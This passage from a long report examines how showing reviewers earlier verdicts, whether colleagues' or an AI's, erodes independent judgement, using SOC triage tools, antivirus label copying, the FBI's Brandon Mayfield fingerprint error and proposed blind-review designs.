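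Freitas and Gharib counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the analyst's own verdict. If everyone at a company mistakes a certain attack for a false alarm, a model that repeats the mistake scores well. The 87% therefore measures how well the model predicts analysts' decisions, as with Crossmod, the Reddit system that predicts moderators' decisions.

The detailed results for one region also show how an average can hide the most serious mistakes:

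| Analysts' verdict | Model predicted true positive | Model predicted benign positive | Model predicted false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

Of the 1,149 incidents that analysts judged to be real attacks, the model called 220, or 19%, harmless. Freitas and Gharib describe such errors as rare, at 2.4% of all incidents, but most incidents were not attacks. These counts include predictions the system would not have been confident enough to show, so the share of attacks missed is probably lower among displayed recommendations. An analyst whose job is to catch attacks needs to know that share more than the overall precision.

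Microsoft's security researchers judged one suggested similar incident for each of 1,000 incidents. They looked for shared attack patterns, signs of compromise and types of evidence, and rated 94% of the matches relevant and 2% dissimilar. They did not test whether the same verdict was right for both incidents in a match. Two logins from the same foreign country may be a relevant match even if an employee on holiday made one and a thief made the other.

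Customers also responded positively to 89% of recommendations, which Microsoft measured by whether customers confirmed or dismissed each one. The figure could be high because the recommendations were good or because analysts confirmed whatever they saw.

### The loop from one verdict to the next

The model learns from analysts' verdicts, so an analyst may see a recommendation based on a colleague's earlier verdict. If the analyst accepts it, that acceptance is another verdict. Freitas and Gharib describe weekly training on customers' verdicts and mention no step that removes those given after an analyst saw a recommendation. Accepted recommendations therefore seem to re-enter the training data, although they do not state this.

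Suppose a new kind of attack looks like a familiar false alarm. Analysts working alone wrongly dismiss 92% of these attacks, so a model trained on their verdicts learns to recommend "false positive". Half the analysts then accept the recommendation without looking, and the other half judge as before. Analysts now dismiss 96% of the attacks, so the share of correct verdicts in the next training set falls from 8% to 4%. The model is wrong about every one of these attacks, but its accuracy, measured against the analysts' verdicts, rises from 92% to 96%.

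The loop strengthens the majority view, whether that view is right or wrong, so it can also reduce mistakes. If analysts working alone had recognised 92% of the attacks, the model would have recommended the right verdict, and the same behaviour would have halved their errors.

Two features of the system limit this effect. Because of the confidence requirement, the model mostly recommends verdicts where analysts already agree. Microsoft also caps the training data at 1,000 incidents per verdict for each set of detectors. If analysts in a region dismissed 20,000 such incidents and judged 800 to be attacks, the model trains on 1,000 dismissals and all 800 attacks. Microsoft introduced the cap to save computer memory, but it also gives minority verdicts on common incidents much more weight.

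Before deploying a new model, Microsoft checks that it performs about as well as earlier ones. This check is unlikely to reveal a mistake that the model shares with analysts, because it scores the model against analysts' verdicts.

### How the products work in 2026

According to Microsoft's current documentation, guided response still recommends a classification and learns from previous investigations. Analysts can press "View similar incidents" and use the results to classify the new incident. The documentation does not specify whether the 2024 search rule still applies. In an earlier Microsoft walkthrough, the analyst picks a verdict from a menu inside the recommendations panel, so she can see the AI's advice as she chooses.

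Microsoft also offers an agent that judges some alerts by itself. According to Microsoft, it closes those it considers false positives and leaves real threats open for an analyst. It is generally available for emails that employees report as phishing, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. An analyst can change its verdict, but nobody has to look at an alert once it is closed. The agent's performance page reports its activity, speed and computing use, none of which would reveal a wrongly closed alert.

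Graewer (2026), in *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, says that the phishing agent learns when analysts confirm or override its verdicts. Microsoft describes a narrower process. An analyst who changes a verdict can write an explanation and choose to teach it to the agent, which stores it as a "lesson". Otherwise, the change goes only into an audit record. By this account, an analyst who passively accepts a verdict teaches the agent nothing, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 loop.

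The lessons can still spread one person's judgement widely. In an example from Microsoft, an analyst tells the agent that emails from hrtools.com come from a training supplier and are not phishing unless the link leads to malware. The agent then applies this to later emails, much as Meta's software applied one moderator's mistake to every copy of a cartoon. If a criminal took over the supplier's email account and sent a fake invoice without malware, the lesson would make the agent more likely to decide that the email was not phishing.

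Earlier lessons also have an advantage over later ones. Microsoft advises analysts to keep new feedback consistent with old feedback, and the software flags conflicts. An analyst who disagrees with a colleague's lesson must either rewrite her own or get a security administrator to reject the older one. This keeps the agent's instructions consistent and exposes disagreements for an administrator to examine, but it also makes repeating the first opinion easier than challenging it, even when that opinion is wrong.

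SentinelOne says its Purple AI product gives analysts "immediate visibility" into how other customers and the company's own experts handled similar alerts. Techzine describes a similarity score based on other customers' results, where a high score means that those customers also consider the activity dangerous.

SentinelOne trains a related feature, Community Verdict, on investigations by its own managed security service. Its *Purple AI* page says that the "global analyst community" continuously refines the feature, but also that the company never uses customer data to train its models, so it isn't clear what the community contributes.

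Analysts at different companies can still influence each other if they all see the same score for an alert, even though they can't watch each other work and have little reason to fear each other's disapproval. Suppose 20 companies examine an alert and dismiss it, and another 200 dismiss it because of the resulting score. The 220 dismissals would then represent at most 20 independent opinions.

Analysts may also do less of the investigation themselves. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) reports that in June 2026 SentinelOne gave all customers access to investigations that start without an analyst. A company executive told MSSP Alert that people had spent 20 to 30 minutes investigating each critical alert. They can now start with a verdict and the evidence for it. In laboratory experiments, people gave extra weight to evidence they had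 gathered themselves, so analysts who only read the software's findings may be more willing to defer.

Colleagues' opinions can also reach an analyst through the model's verdict. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained CrowdStrike's model on about 388,000 alerts that people at one large SOC had labelled. The model's inputs can include comments that analysts wrote about related alerts. An analyst who reads both the comments and the verdict may count the same opinion twice.

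CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes a verdict as "either right or wrong", and here too a verdict counts as right if it matches the human label. Khanna and colleagues set the model to close alerts automatically, aiming for 98% of the closed alerts to be harmless. On alerts from a later week, the figure was 90.8% according to the human labels, so about 92 of every 1,000 closed alerts would have been malicious instead of the intended 20. Khanna and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and regular recalibration, which would require people to keep producing reliable labels.

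### What SOC staff said about colleagues' decisions

The interviews by Ehsan and colleagues include security workers' views on peer history. Eleven of the 29 participants worked in cybersecurity, including five SOC analysts. In the sales exercise described in the first section, most participants lowered their prices after seeing colleagues' responses, and the prices bunched together.

The lower prices alone don't explain the bunching, because the standard deviation also fell relative to the average price, from 52% to 21%. But the exercise had no control group, and participants priced software instead of judging alerts, so it can't show how much a similar display would change an analyst's verdict.

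The participants' comments about their own work are more relevant. A SOC architect said that knowing how a senior analyst responded to a recommendation could be "the difference maker". The analyst who said that having company "distributes the risk" was imagining a meeting after a mistake, where someone has to admit that they blindly followed the machine.

Ehsan and colleagues present this remark as evidence that support from colleagues could help people challenge an AI. Such support could also make people more comfortable accepting a wrong verdict, since they would feel protected by not being alone in it. Reputational herding has the same self-protective motive, but the remark describes how a person might feel and doesn't show that anyone changed a verdict because of that feeling.

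Analysts who can't see how their peers handled similar cases may make a different mistake. One participant said that when people don't know what colleagues elsewhere are doing, they may ignore even a good AI recommendation because doing nothing seems safest. Seeing colleagues' decisions might lead them to act on a real threat.

Some teams had created their own records of colleagues' past verdicts. One kept a timeline of false alarms by hand, and another linked its incident reports to a chat channel with comments. Removing colleagues' verdicts from the security software would not have made these analysts independent, because they could still find them in these records.

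Participants cared most about what a colleague had decided and how it turned out, and almost as much about the reasons. They ranked the colleague's identity and the date well below these. Some participants, mainly data scientists, wanted to train the AI on colleagues' decisions and comments. That might provide information the AI lacks, but it would also create the same kind of loop as in guided response.

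### Label copying among antivirus engines

Antivirus companies can also see one another's verdicts. VirusTotal, an online service, scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, known as engines, and reports which ones flag each file as malicious. Researchers often classify a file as malware once a certain number of engines flag it. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) point out in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* that this method treats the engines as independent voters.

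Suppose each of 60 engines has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless file. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five flag it is about 0.03%. If four of the engines always copy a fifth, that chance rises to about 1%, because one mistake produces five flags.

Joyce and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found signs of copying among antivirus engines. Mohaisen and Alrawi noticed that many engines' results followed those of a leading product, and suspected that companies were copying or sharing information. Zhu and colleagues scanned 14,000 files every day for more than a year, tracked how the engines' verdicts changed, and concluded that companies widely copy one another's labels. Changes over time are better evidence of copying than agreement alone, although some companies may react more slowly to the same new information.

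A more direct test is to plant a false verdict and see whether others repeat it. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, said in 2010 that it had labelled ten harmless files as malicious and that up to 14 other companies' engines flagged them within about ten days. An engine that examined the files independently would have had no good reason to flag them. Kaspersky was complaining about its competitors, so it had an interest in the result.

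Joyce and colleagues examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. They estimated that direct links between antivirus engines explained about 60% of the agreement on whether files were malicious. The other 40% needed a more complicated explanation, so they concluded that copying and similar links account for less of the agreement than researchers had assumed.

The 60% is not an estimate of copying either, because direct links include products from the same company and technology licensed between companies. The method can also attribute agreement to a direct link when two engines are independently accurate. If one engine catches 90% of malicious files and another independently catches 80%, they will agree on 74% of those files.

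The antivirus evidence shows that copying happens, but not how common it is. It also concerns companies whose software can copy a label automatically, whereas an analyst can open an incident and investigate. It is still relevant to SOCs because an analyst's evidence can include a list of engines that flagged a file. If twenty engines flagged it, some may have copied others, just as some colleagues may have when nine of ten confirmed an incident.

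### Measuring herding among analysts

The vendors' papers compared the vendors' models with analysts' verdicts, and Ehsan and colleagues asked people in interviews to imagine using a display. None of this work measured herding among SOC analysts or compared those who could see colleagues' earlier decisions with those who couldn't.

Freitas and Gharib released a dataset of one million incidents with analysts' verdicts, but it can't be used for this comparison because none of its columns identifies the analyst or records which recommendation or similar incidents she saw.

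Microsoft's internal records might be more useful. Guided response hides inexact matches with a similarity score below 0.9, so Microsoft could compare new incidents whose closest inexact match scored just above 0.9 with those where it scored just below. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that analysts saw the match only in the first. If verdicts in the first group agreed with the earlier ones much more often, the display would be the likely reason. Experts would then have to re-examine a sample of both groups to find out whether the extra agreement had made the analysts more accurate.

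## The fingerprint misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had matched his fingerprint to one on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert wrongly endorsed the match. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces who looked at the prints, in what order, and what they knew at the time, which ordinary review records rarely show. The case predates modern AI, but it began much as an AI flag does, with software proposing possible matches for people to accept or reject.

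### From a database search to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the bag. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases covering more than 47 million people.

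The search of criminal records returned 20 candidates ranked by similarity, with Mayfield fourth. His prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager, though he was not convicted. Green compared the prints on 16 March, concluded that they matched and, as was usual, stopped checking the other candidates. A second examiner confirmed the match on 19 March, and FBI agents began watching Mayfield around the clock.

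On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its match and sent Michael Wieners, a unit chief, to Madrid to explain it. The Spanish agreed to look again, but the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, before they had finished. On 19 May, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. A judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in jail. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May and apologised.

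### What each examiner knew

| Examiner | What he did | What he knew of earlier conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, FBI | Made the first comparison | There were none, but Wieners told him partway through that the comparison looked good |
| John Massey, FBI contractor | Made the official verification | An FBI examiner had declared a match |
| Michael Wieners, FBI | Agreed without making a full examination | Green and Massey had both declared a match |
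| Kenneth Moses, court-appointed expert | Compared the prints two months later | The FBI had declared a match |

Massey had 35 years' experience. Under the FBI's procedures, a verifier knew that a colleague had declared a match but not which features the colleague had relied on. It is hard to tell how much knowing about the match influenced Massey, because he declined to be interviewed and the FBI required verifiers to record only the word "verified", a signature and a date. Wieners recalled that Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, so he probably did not rush the check. Several colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not have swayed him. Their assurances are weak evidence, since pathologists who said the same about themselves still shifted their own diagnoses towards the ones they saw.

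Wieners admitted that knowing the other two men's conclusions had biased his own review, because he thought highly of their skills. The upper left part of the print looked nothing like Mayfield's and gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch.

The court had asked Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he must have known of it, though the Inspector General does not record everything he heard beforehand. He found 16 corresponding features and testified that Mayfield had left the print, but called the comparison "quite difficult".

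Another FBI unit chief did what the procedures called a peer review, but he checked only the report's format and required contents. By the time the FBI issued the report, a first examiner, a verifier and a unit chief had agreed on the match, and the report had been peer reviewed. Only two people had made a full comparison, and one of them had known the expected answer.

At least two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other did not believe that the upper left part came from a separate touch, but he also ran out of time and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing. Neither opinion entered the record, so anyone reading the file would have seen unanimous support for the match.

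### What a blind second review could have changed

The Inspector General blamed the error mainly on the unusual similarity of the two men's prints and on mistakes in how the FBI examiners compared them. A blind second review would have helped with only some of these problems.

Mayfield's print looked like Daoud's. Green charted 15 features that the bag print seemed to share with Mayfield's, and other FBI examiners later used 10 of the same features to identify Daoud. Large databases make such look-alikes more likely. If the wrong finger had a one-in-100-million chance of looking this similar, comparing a print with one suspect's ten fingers would carry a one-in-10-million chance of finding a look-alike. The FBI's databases held about 470 million fingerprints, so they would contain about five look-alikes on average, and the software would show them to an examiner.

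Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications, all but one involving a candidate from a computer search. In the Mayfield case, the search had found an unusually misleading print. The examiners were not simply deferring to the software, since most searches produced no match and Green had rejected its candidates for at least seven other prints from the case. A blind reviewer would have compared the same two prints and might have made the same mistake independently.

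The examiners also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. The other five features on Green's chart did not correspond to anything on Daoud's finger, and none was among the seven that Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. He seems to have found them in blurred parts of the bag print because Mayfield's print led him to expect them there. A second examiner who doesn't know the first result can still make this mistake if she sees both prints at once. To prevent it, she has to record what she sees in the crime-scene print before she looks at the suspect's.

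Blind review would have removed the verifier's knowledge of the result, but experts disagree about whether that knowledge contributed to the error. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened called the verification "tainted". The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it was, partly because Moses, who had no reason to protect an FBI colleague, reached the same conclusion as the verifier.

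Moses's independence from the FBI makes reputational herding less likely, but he could still have treated the FBI's match as evidence, as people do in an information cascade. His agreement therefore can't show that Massey would have confirmed the match without knowing that another examiner had already made it.

The FBI's rules also made disagreement awkward. A verifier who reached a different conclusion had to go through a supervisor, who could ask someone else to verify the match. No policy required the FBI to record the first verifier's refusal. If half of all examiners would accept a particular false match, a supervisor who can ask two of them has a 75% chance of getting a confirmation. Wieners had not had to resolve any disagreements since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. This could be because the first examiners were careful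 or because verifiers rarely challenged them.

The FBI laboratory was reluctant to reconsider the match. Two days after the negative Spanish report, before learning the reasons for it, the laboratory told investigators that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. The Inspector General attributed this reluctance mainly to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners. The examiners had not known Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By the time the laboratory defended the match, they knew that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, which probably made them less willing to reconsider.

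A blind review in March would not have corrected this overconfidence, and a second blind confirmation might have increased it. The Inspector General thought the FBI should have asked for the Spanish examiners' reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. That review could also have been blind if the new examiner had not known about the dispute.

The Spanish examiners also knew that the FBI had named Mayfield. They heard Wieners's presentation and still concluded that the differences were too great for a match. People who know an earlier verdict therefore do not always copy it. But the Spanish examiners worked for a different organisation and already had a reason for doubt, because an American seemed an unlikely associate of their other suspects.

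When the FBI re-examined the case with Daoud's prints, Wieners quickly came to believe that the disputed print was Daoud's but kept this to himself because he doubted his own objectivity. Green still thought it was Mayfield's. The laboratory first declared the print of "no value" for identifying anyone, and did not name Daoud as its source until July.

### Experiments with known and unknown conclusions

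Itiel Dror, a psychologist, and his colleagues used the Mayfield case to test whether an earlier conclusion affects examiners. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework several years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Four of the five changed their answer. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that examiners in this study tended to switch to a non-match or say that they could not decide. They were biased towards rejecting a match, whereas the FBI's verifiers may have been biased towards accepting one.

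In another early study, Dror and a colleague told examiners that a suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints. That was only four out of 24, and examiners sometimes change their minds without prompting. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested 72 examiners after about seven months, under conditions designed to minimise bias. These examiners changed about 11% of their identifications and 10% of their exclusions, mostly to "inconclusive". The misleading information may therefore account for well under half of the 17%, although the two studies used different prints.

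In 2009, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested the verification step. One group of fingerprint specialists received no background information, another received a report that suggested a conclusion, and a third received conclusions from an internationally known expert, who led them to believe that the case was his own. The specialists who had seen a conclusion gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who had not. Laypeople who did a similar exercise were more easily led into wrong answers.

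So an earlier conclusion can make experts more cautious instead of more compliant. The specialists may have been unusually careful because they knew researchers were studying their work, or because a famous colleague's involvement made the case seem difficult. But an examiner who declines to give an answer may also fail to confirm a correct match.

Evidence from real firearms casework points the other way. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study in which a second examiner checked a colleague's conclusions about bullets and cartridge cases. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. If examiners who knew it disagreed in 10% of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 36%. The effect was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The correct answers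 in these cases were unknown, so the extra disagreements could have been corrections or new mistakes.

Effort may explain the difference, as with the urn experiments, because examiners at work can save time on a case a colleague has already solved. The firearms result is probably the better warning for a bank or security team, because it comes from people doing their ordinary jobs.

### How the rules have changed

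In 2004, the FBI already defined verification as an "independent examination" by another qualified examiner. In practice, the second examiner repeated the work but could know the first examiner's conclusion.

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review team proposed one blind verification per case. The verifier would receive decoy prints along with the real ones, and up to 10% of these packages would contain no print that a colleague had already matched. The Inspector General supported the idea but warned that verifiers would be able to tell which check was blind and might be less careful with the rest. He instead recommended inserting false matches into a small share of all verifications, chosen by someone other than the first examiner. He also suggested an extra independent verification whenever an identification depended on a single print and a database search, as Mayfield's had.

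The Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), found that FBI examiners now had to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they saw any suspect's print. This rule, which some other laboratories lacked, addresses backward reasoning. The FBI also had a written procedure for blind verification, which it revised in April 2011. But in ordinary verifications, the second examiner still knew the first examiner's result.

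Some English breast-screening centres routinely hide the first reader's opinion, but there seems to be no national count of how many US forensic laboratories do the same. As a first step towards finding out, Neuman, Hong and colleagues (2022) collected written procedures from 23 laboratories in *Characterizing verification and blind proficiency testing at forensic laboratories*. They also cite a 2014 survey in which only 10% of 409 public crime laboratories used blind proficiency tests, where examiners don't know that a case is a test. Blind proficiency testing is different from blind verification, but the survey suggests that blinding of any kind was uncommon.

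One laboratory's procedure, *Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), defines verification as agreement reached by applying the examination method independently. Like the FBI's old definition, it does not require the second examiner to be unaware of the first conclusion. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that some laboratories withhold case details that examiners don't need, such as a suspect's history. Even then, a verifier may still know what her colleague decided.

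*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls verification by someone who knows the result "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression of a second independent opinion. It describes an examiner who made a false match in a firearms proficiency test and reported that a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded". The criticism is right about that impression, but it goes too far if it means that such checks never catch errors, since examiners in the European study sometimes disagreed with conclusions they already knew.

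### How much the confirmations were worth

An outsider who counts approvals as separate checks, like the auditor in the AI model, would have found the case against Mayfield overwhelming. Suppose that one comparison in 1,000 involves a look-alike that half of all examiners would mistake for a match, and that examiners make no other false matches. A single examiner would then make a false match once in 2,000 comparisons. If three examiners' errors were unrelated, all three would make the same false match once in 8 billion comparisons. But all three see the same look-alike, so even if they worked blind, they would all make the false match once in 8,000 comparisons. If the second and third simply followed the first, all three would make it once in 2,000, as often as one examiner working alone.

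In this example, blind review makes the false match a quarter as likely. This is a worthwhile reduction, but much smaller than one might expect from three signatures. The real confirmations of Mayfield's print were probably somewhere between full copying and blind review, and the missing notes make it impossible to say where.

The case can't show how often this happens. After the error, the FBI asked different examiners to recheck 16 earlier identifications from database searches without telling them the original conclusions, and they confirmed all 16. That is reassuring, but the sample is very small. If one identification in six were wrong, 16 chosen at random would still all be right about 5% of the time.

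Mistakes of this kind are also unlikely to come to light. The FBI learned of this one only because Spanish police identified Daoud as the man who had left the print, which the Inspector General attributed to "good fortune". Otherwise, the laboratory's files would probably still list the match to Mayfield as verified.

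## Ways of showing earlier decisions while keeping reviews independent

An organisation could protect independence by hiding every earlier decision, as some English breast-screening centres do, but its reviewers would lose the benefits of seeing those decisions, such as learning how colleagues apply a rule. Several designs are meant to preserve both independence and these benefits by changing when reviewers see earlier decisions, who sees them or what the display contains. Researchers have tested few of these designs on people who review AI outputs.

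### Recording a private judgement first

The simplest design changes only the order of events. The bank's reviewer examines the payment and enters "fraud" or "genuine". The software then shows her the AI's label and her colleagues' verdicts, and she can keep her answer or change it. The log stores both answers.

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes an AI tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and links the AI's points to passages in the document. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper but did not test whether making reviewers evaluate first affects their decisions.

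Recording a judgement doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The medical grant reviewers had already entered their scores and still changed 47% of them, and judging first did little to help news readers correct an AI's mistakes. The main benefit is that the organisation can show reviewers only their colleagues' first answers, so every entry adds evidence and no cascade can start. With 70%-accurate reviewers, the eleventh would then be right 92% of the time, compared with 84% if she saw ordinary decisions.

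The bank can also treat a change of mind as a disagreement. If the second reviewer enters "genuine" and switches to "fraud" after seeing her colleague's verdict, the software can send the payment to a third person instead of recording two confirmations.

This design takes time, because everyone has to examine the item properly. A busy reviewer may enter the answer she expects the AI to give, which would fill the log with guesses that look like private judgements. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) ran two sequences of participants side by side, and later participants could learn from the choices in only one of them. When the financial incentive to follow others was moderately weak, people whose choices were visible went against their own information less often. Telling reviewers that colleagues will rely on their first answers might therefore encourage honest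 ones, although a reviewer who fears looking foolish could react differently.

### Keeping some early reviewers blind

Another option is to hide peer history from the first few reviewers and show it to everyone after them. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) analyses the benefits of making some people decide before they can follow anyone. Their decisions reveal private judgements that a cascade would have hidden.

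The basic cascade model can show how much it helps to have some reviewers work blind, without seeing earlier decisions. Suppose each reviewer is 70% accurate and later reviewers know which colleagues worked blind.

| Reviewers who work blind at the start | Chance that a long sequence settles on the right verdict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 90.1% |
| 9 | 93.7% |

Blinding only the first two reviewers gains nothing in the basic model, because they use their own judgement anyway. Real second reviewers may copy for other reasons, so blinding them can still be worthwhile. Blinding makes early decisions less accurate. The fifth reviewer would be right 82% of the time with peer history but only 70% without it.

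Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied blind decisions scattered through a long sequence. A wrong cascade can last forever if too few people decide blind, but if too many do, their individual mistakes keep the error rate high. The best compromise is for the *t*-th person to decide blind with a probability proportional to 1/*t*.

If reviewers are 70% accurate on their own, then under the formula roughly the first 24 would work without seeing earlier decisions (blind). The share working blind would fall to 24% around the 100th position and 2.4% around the 1,000th, and about 110 of the first 1,000 reviewers would work blind in total. The error rate at position *t* would eventually fall to about 7/*t*. Later reviewers need to know how likely it was that the reviewer at each position worked blind, but they don't need to know who did.

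A bank could use a schedule like this across alerts that depend on the same question about what a rule means. There may be 1,000 such alerts, although no single payment gets 1,000 reviews. In the model, the right answer never changes. Fraud does change, so the bank should keep a minimum share of reviews blind and raise that share after a major update to the AI.

Asking reviewers to trust themselves more is a weaker measure. Peres and colleagues describe a model by Bernardo and Welch in which some people give their own judgement too much weight. If they still give some weight to others' decisions, the group can settle permanently on the wrong answer. Only people who completely ignore earlier decisions remove that risk, and hiding those decisions is the surest way to make reviewers ignore them.

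### Showing reasons and outcomes

Showing reviewers the reasons for earlier decisions and their outcomes can also break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile because one new public fact, no more reliable than a single person's judgement, can end them. People in the model know that the evidence behind a cascade is only slightly better than their own, but real reviewers who see nine confirmations may take them for nine separate checks.

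Lu and colleagues therefore recommend disclosing where a majority's judgements came from. The bank's display could show that nine of ten analysts confirmed the flag, that all ten had seen the AI's label, and that only two decided before seeing a colleague's verdict. The reviewer would then know that the nine confirmations amounted to far fewer than nine independent opinions.

Outcomes are useful only if the bank collects them fairly. Suppose analysts block 80 fraudulent payments and 20 genuine ones, and customers complain about half of the genuine ones. The bank learns of 10 mistakes, so a display based on complaints would show 90% of the blocks as correct when only 80% were. To avoid this, the bank could investigate a random sample of blocked payments and display the sample's error rate.

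Reviewers need time to write down their reasons, and a bad reason can still persuade a colleague. In the Mayfield case, Michael Wieners doubted part of the fingerprint match but accepted his colleague's explanation for the difference between the prints. Showing a reviewer her colleagues' reasons is therefore safer after she has recorded her own judgement.

### Using past cases as precedents

Moderators often disagree because a written rule is vague, and past cases can show them what their community means by it. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Case Law Grounding*. Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from one of three communities. Sixty online workers, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5.

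Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case, along with the earlier decisions, and marked which were relevant. Software then gave the new case the most common decision among the marked cases. The most similar case settled ties.

This method matched the correct answer more often than written rules did, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five communities. In the fifth, which judges personal conflicts, the difference was 3.3 points and could have been due to chance. The samples were small, and the largest improvement, in a community about COVID-19, came from a single batch of ten comments.

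The participants who saw past cases also made their own final decisions, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups that had improved, these decisions were not significantly better than those of people using written rules. In the fifth, they were 20 points better. Participants could often recognise the relevant cases but did not follow them closely enough, much as people in urn experiments give too little weight to others' choices. So the experiment supports binding precedents more than it supports the usual kind of peer history, where the reviewer sees past cases and then decides freely.

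Chen and Zhang's "correct" answers were also people's judgements. For Reddit comments, they used the moderators' actual decisions, and for toxicity, the average rating from a similar group of people. The participants therefore became better at reproducing their community's decisions. If moderators had wrongly removed a class of harmless comments, a participant who repeated the mistake would have counted as accurate.

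That is a sensible measure when a community is entitled to set its own standards, and it supports using precedents at the bank for questions about what a rule means. But when analysts decide whether a payment is fraudulent, binding precedents would make their decisions more consistent, not necessarily more accurate. Two reviewers who followed the same cases would also no longer provide two independent checks.

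The number of cases shown also matters. In Chen and Zhang's simulations, results became less predictable with only one or three cases, and sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right answer. A case bank that displays only a few cases could include the closest case for each verdict. The reviewer would then have to work out which facts separated the cases instead of counting verdicts.

### Giving reviewers different AI signals

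The designs so far deal mainly with copying between people, but reviewers can also make the same mistake because they all see the same AI verdict. An organisation could reduce this risk by giving reviewers predictions from different AI systems.

Lu and colleagues simulated groups of 60 people, each 70% accurate on their own. In one version, everyone saw the same AI prediction, while in the other, each person saw a separate prediction with independent errors. The table shows the results for a mixed group in which 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much.

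| | Shared prediction | Separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 85%-accurate AI: group right | 85% | 99% |
| 85%-accurate AI: AI errors corrected | 19% | 99% |
| 60%-accurate AI: group right | 77% | 88% |
| 60%-accurate AI: AI errors corrected | 55% | 83% |

The gain was also large when everyone trusted a strong AI too much, with the share of AI errors that the group corrected rising from zero to about 97%. Someone who always follows her AI adds no judgement of her own, but colleagues can see from her decision what a different AI predicted. The group can then combine many AI predictions instead of repeating one.

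The simulation probably exaggerates what an organisation could achieve, because real AI systems often learn from similar data and fail on the same items. Suppose two reviewers each follow a different AI system, and each system misjudges 15% of payments. If the errors are independent, both reviewers are wrong 2.25% of the time. If one system repeats the other's answer on half of the payments, both are wrong 8.6% of the time, which is still better than the 15% with a shared AI.

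Different signals also create more work. If their errors are independent, the two systems in this example would disagree on a quarter of all payments, and someone would have to resolve each disagreement. This arrangement also differs from showing everyone the same three or five AI opinions, which is still a shared signal and brought little or no improvement in the experiment with several AI advisers.

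### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

A full panel for every item would be too expensive for most organisations. Venire, a system that Koshy and colleagues designed for Reddit, tries to identify the items that most need one. It learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, then predicts how the whole team would judge a new comment. If it predicts a split, or expects most colleagues to disagree with the moderator handling the comment, it recommends a vote. Moderators can't see how their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves.

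Koshy and colleagues first simulated panels using 107,620 comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. A panel consisted of two people, plus a third if they disagreed. The best strategy was to prioritize comments where the first person's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels produced about the same consistency as sending all of them. With a smaller set of comments and a real rule from the community r/ChangeMyView, about 60% had to go to panels to achieve this.

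Collecting two more votes on the comments that people were most likely to disagree about did not improve consistency on the first dataset. When opinion is almost evenly split, the extra votes are nearly as likely to favour the minority view as the majority view. They can still show that the rule is unclear, which gives the team a reason to rewrite it.

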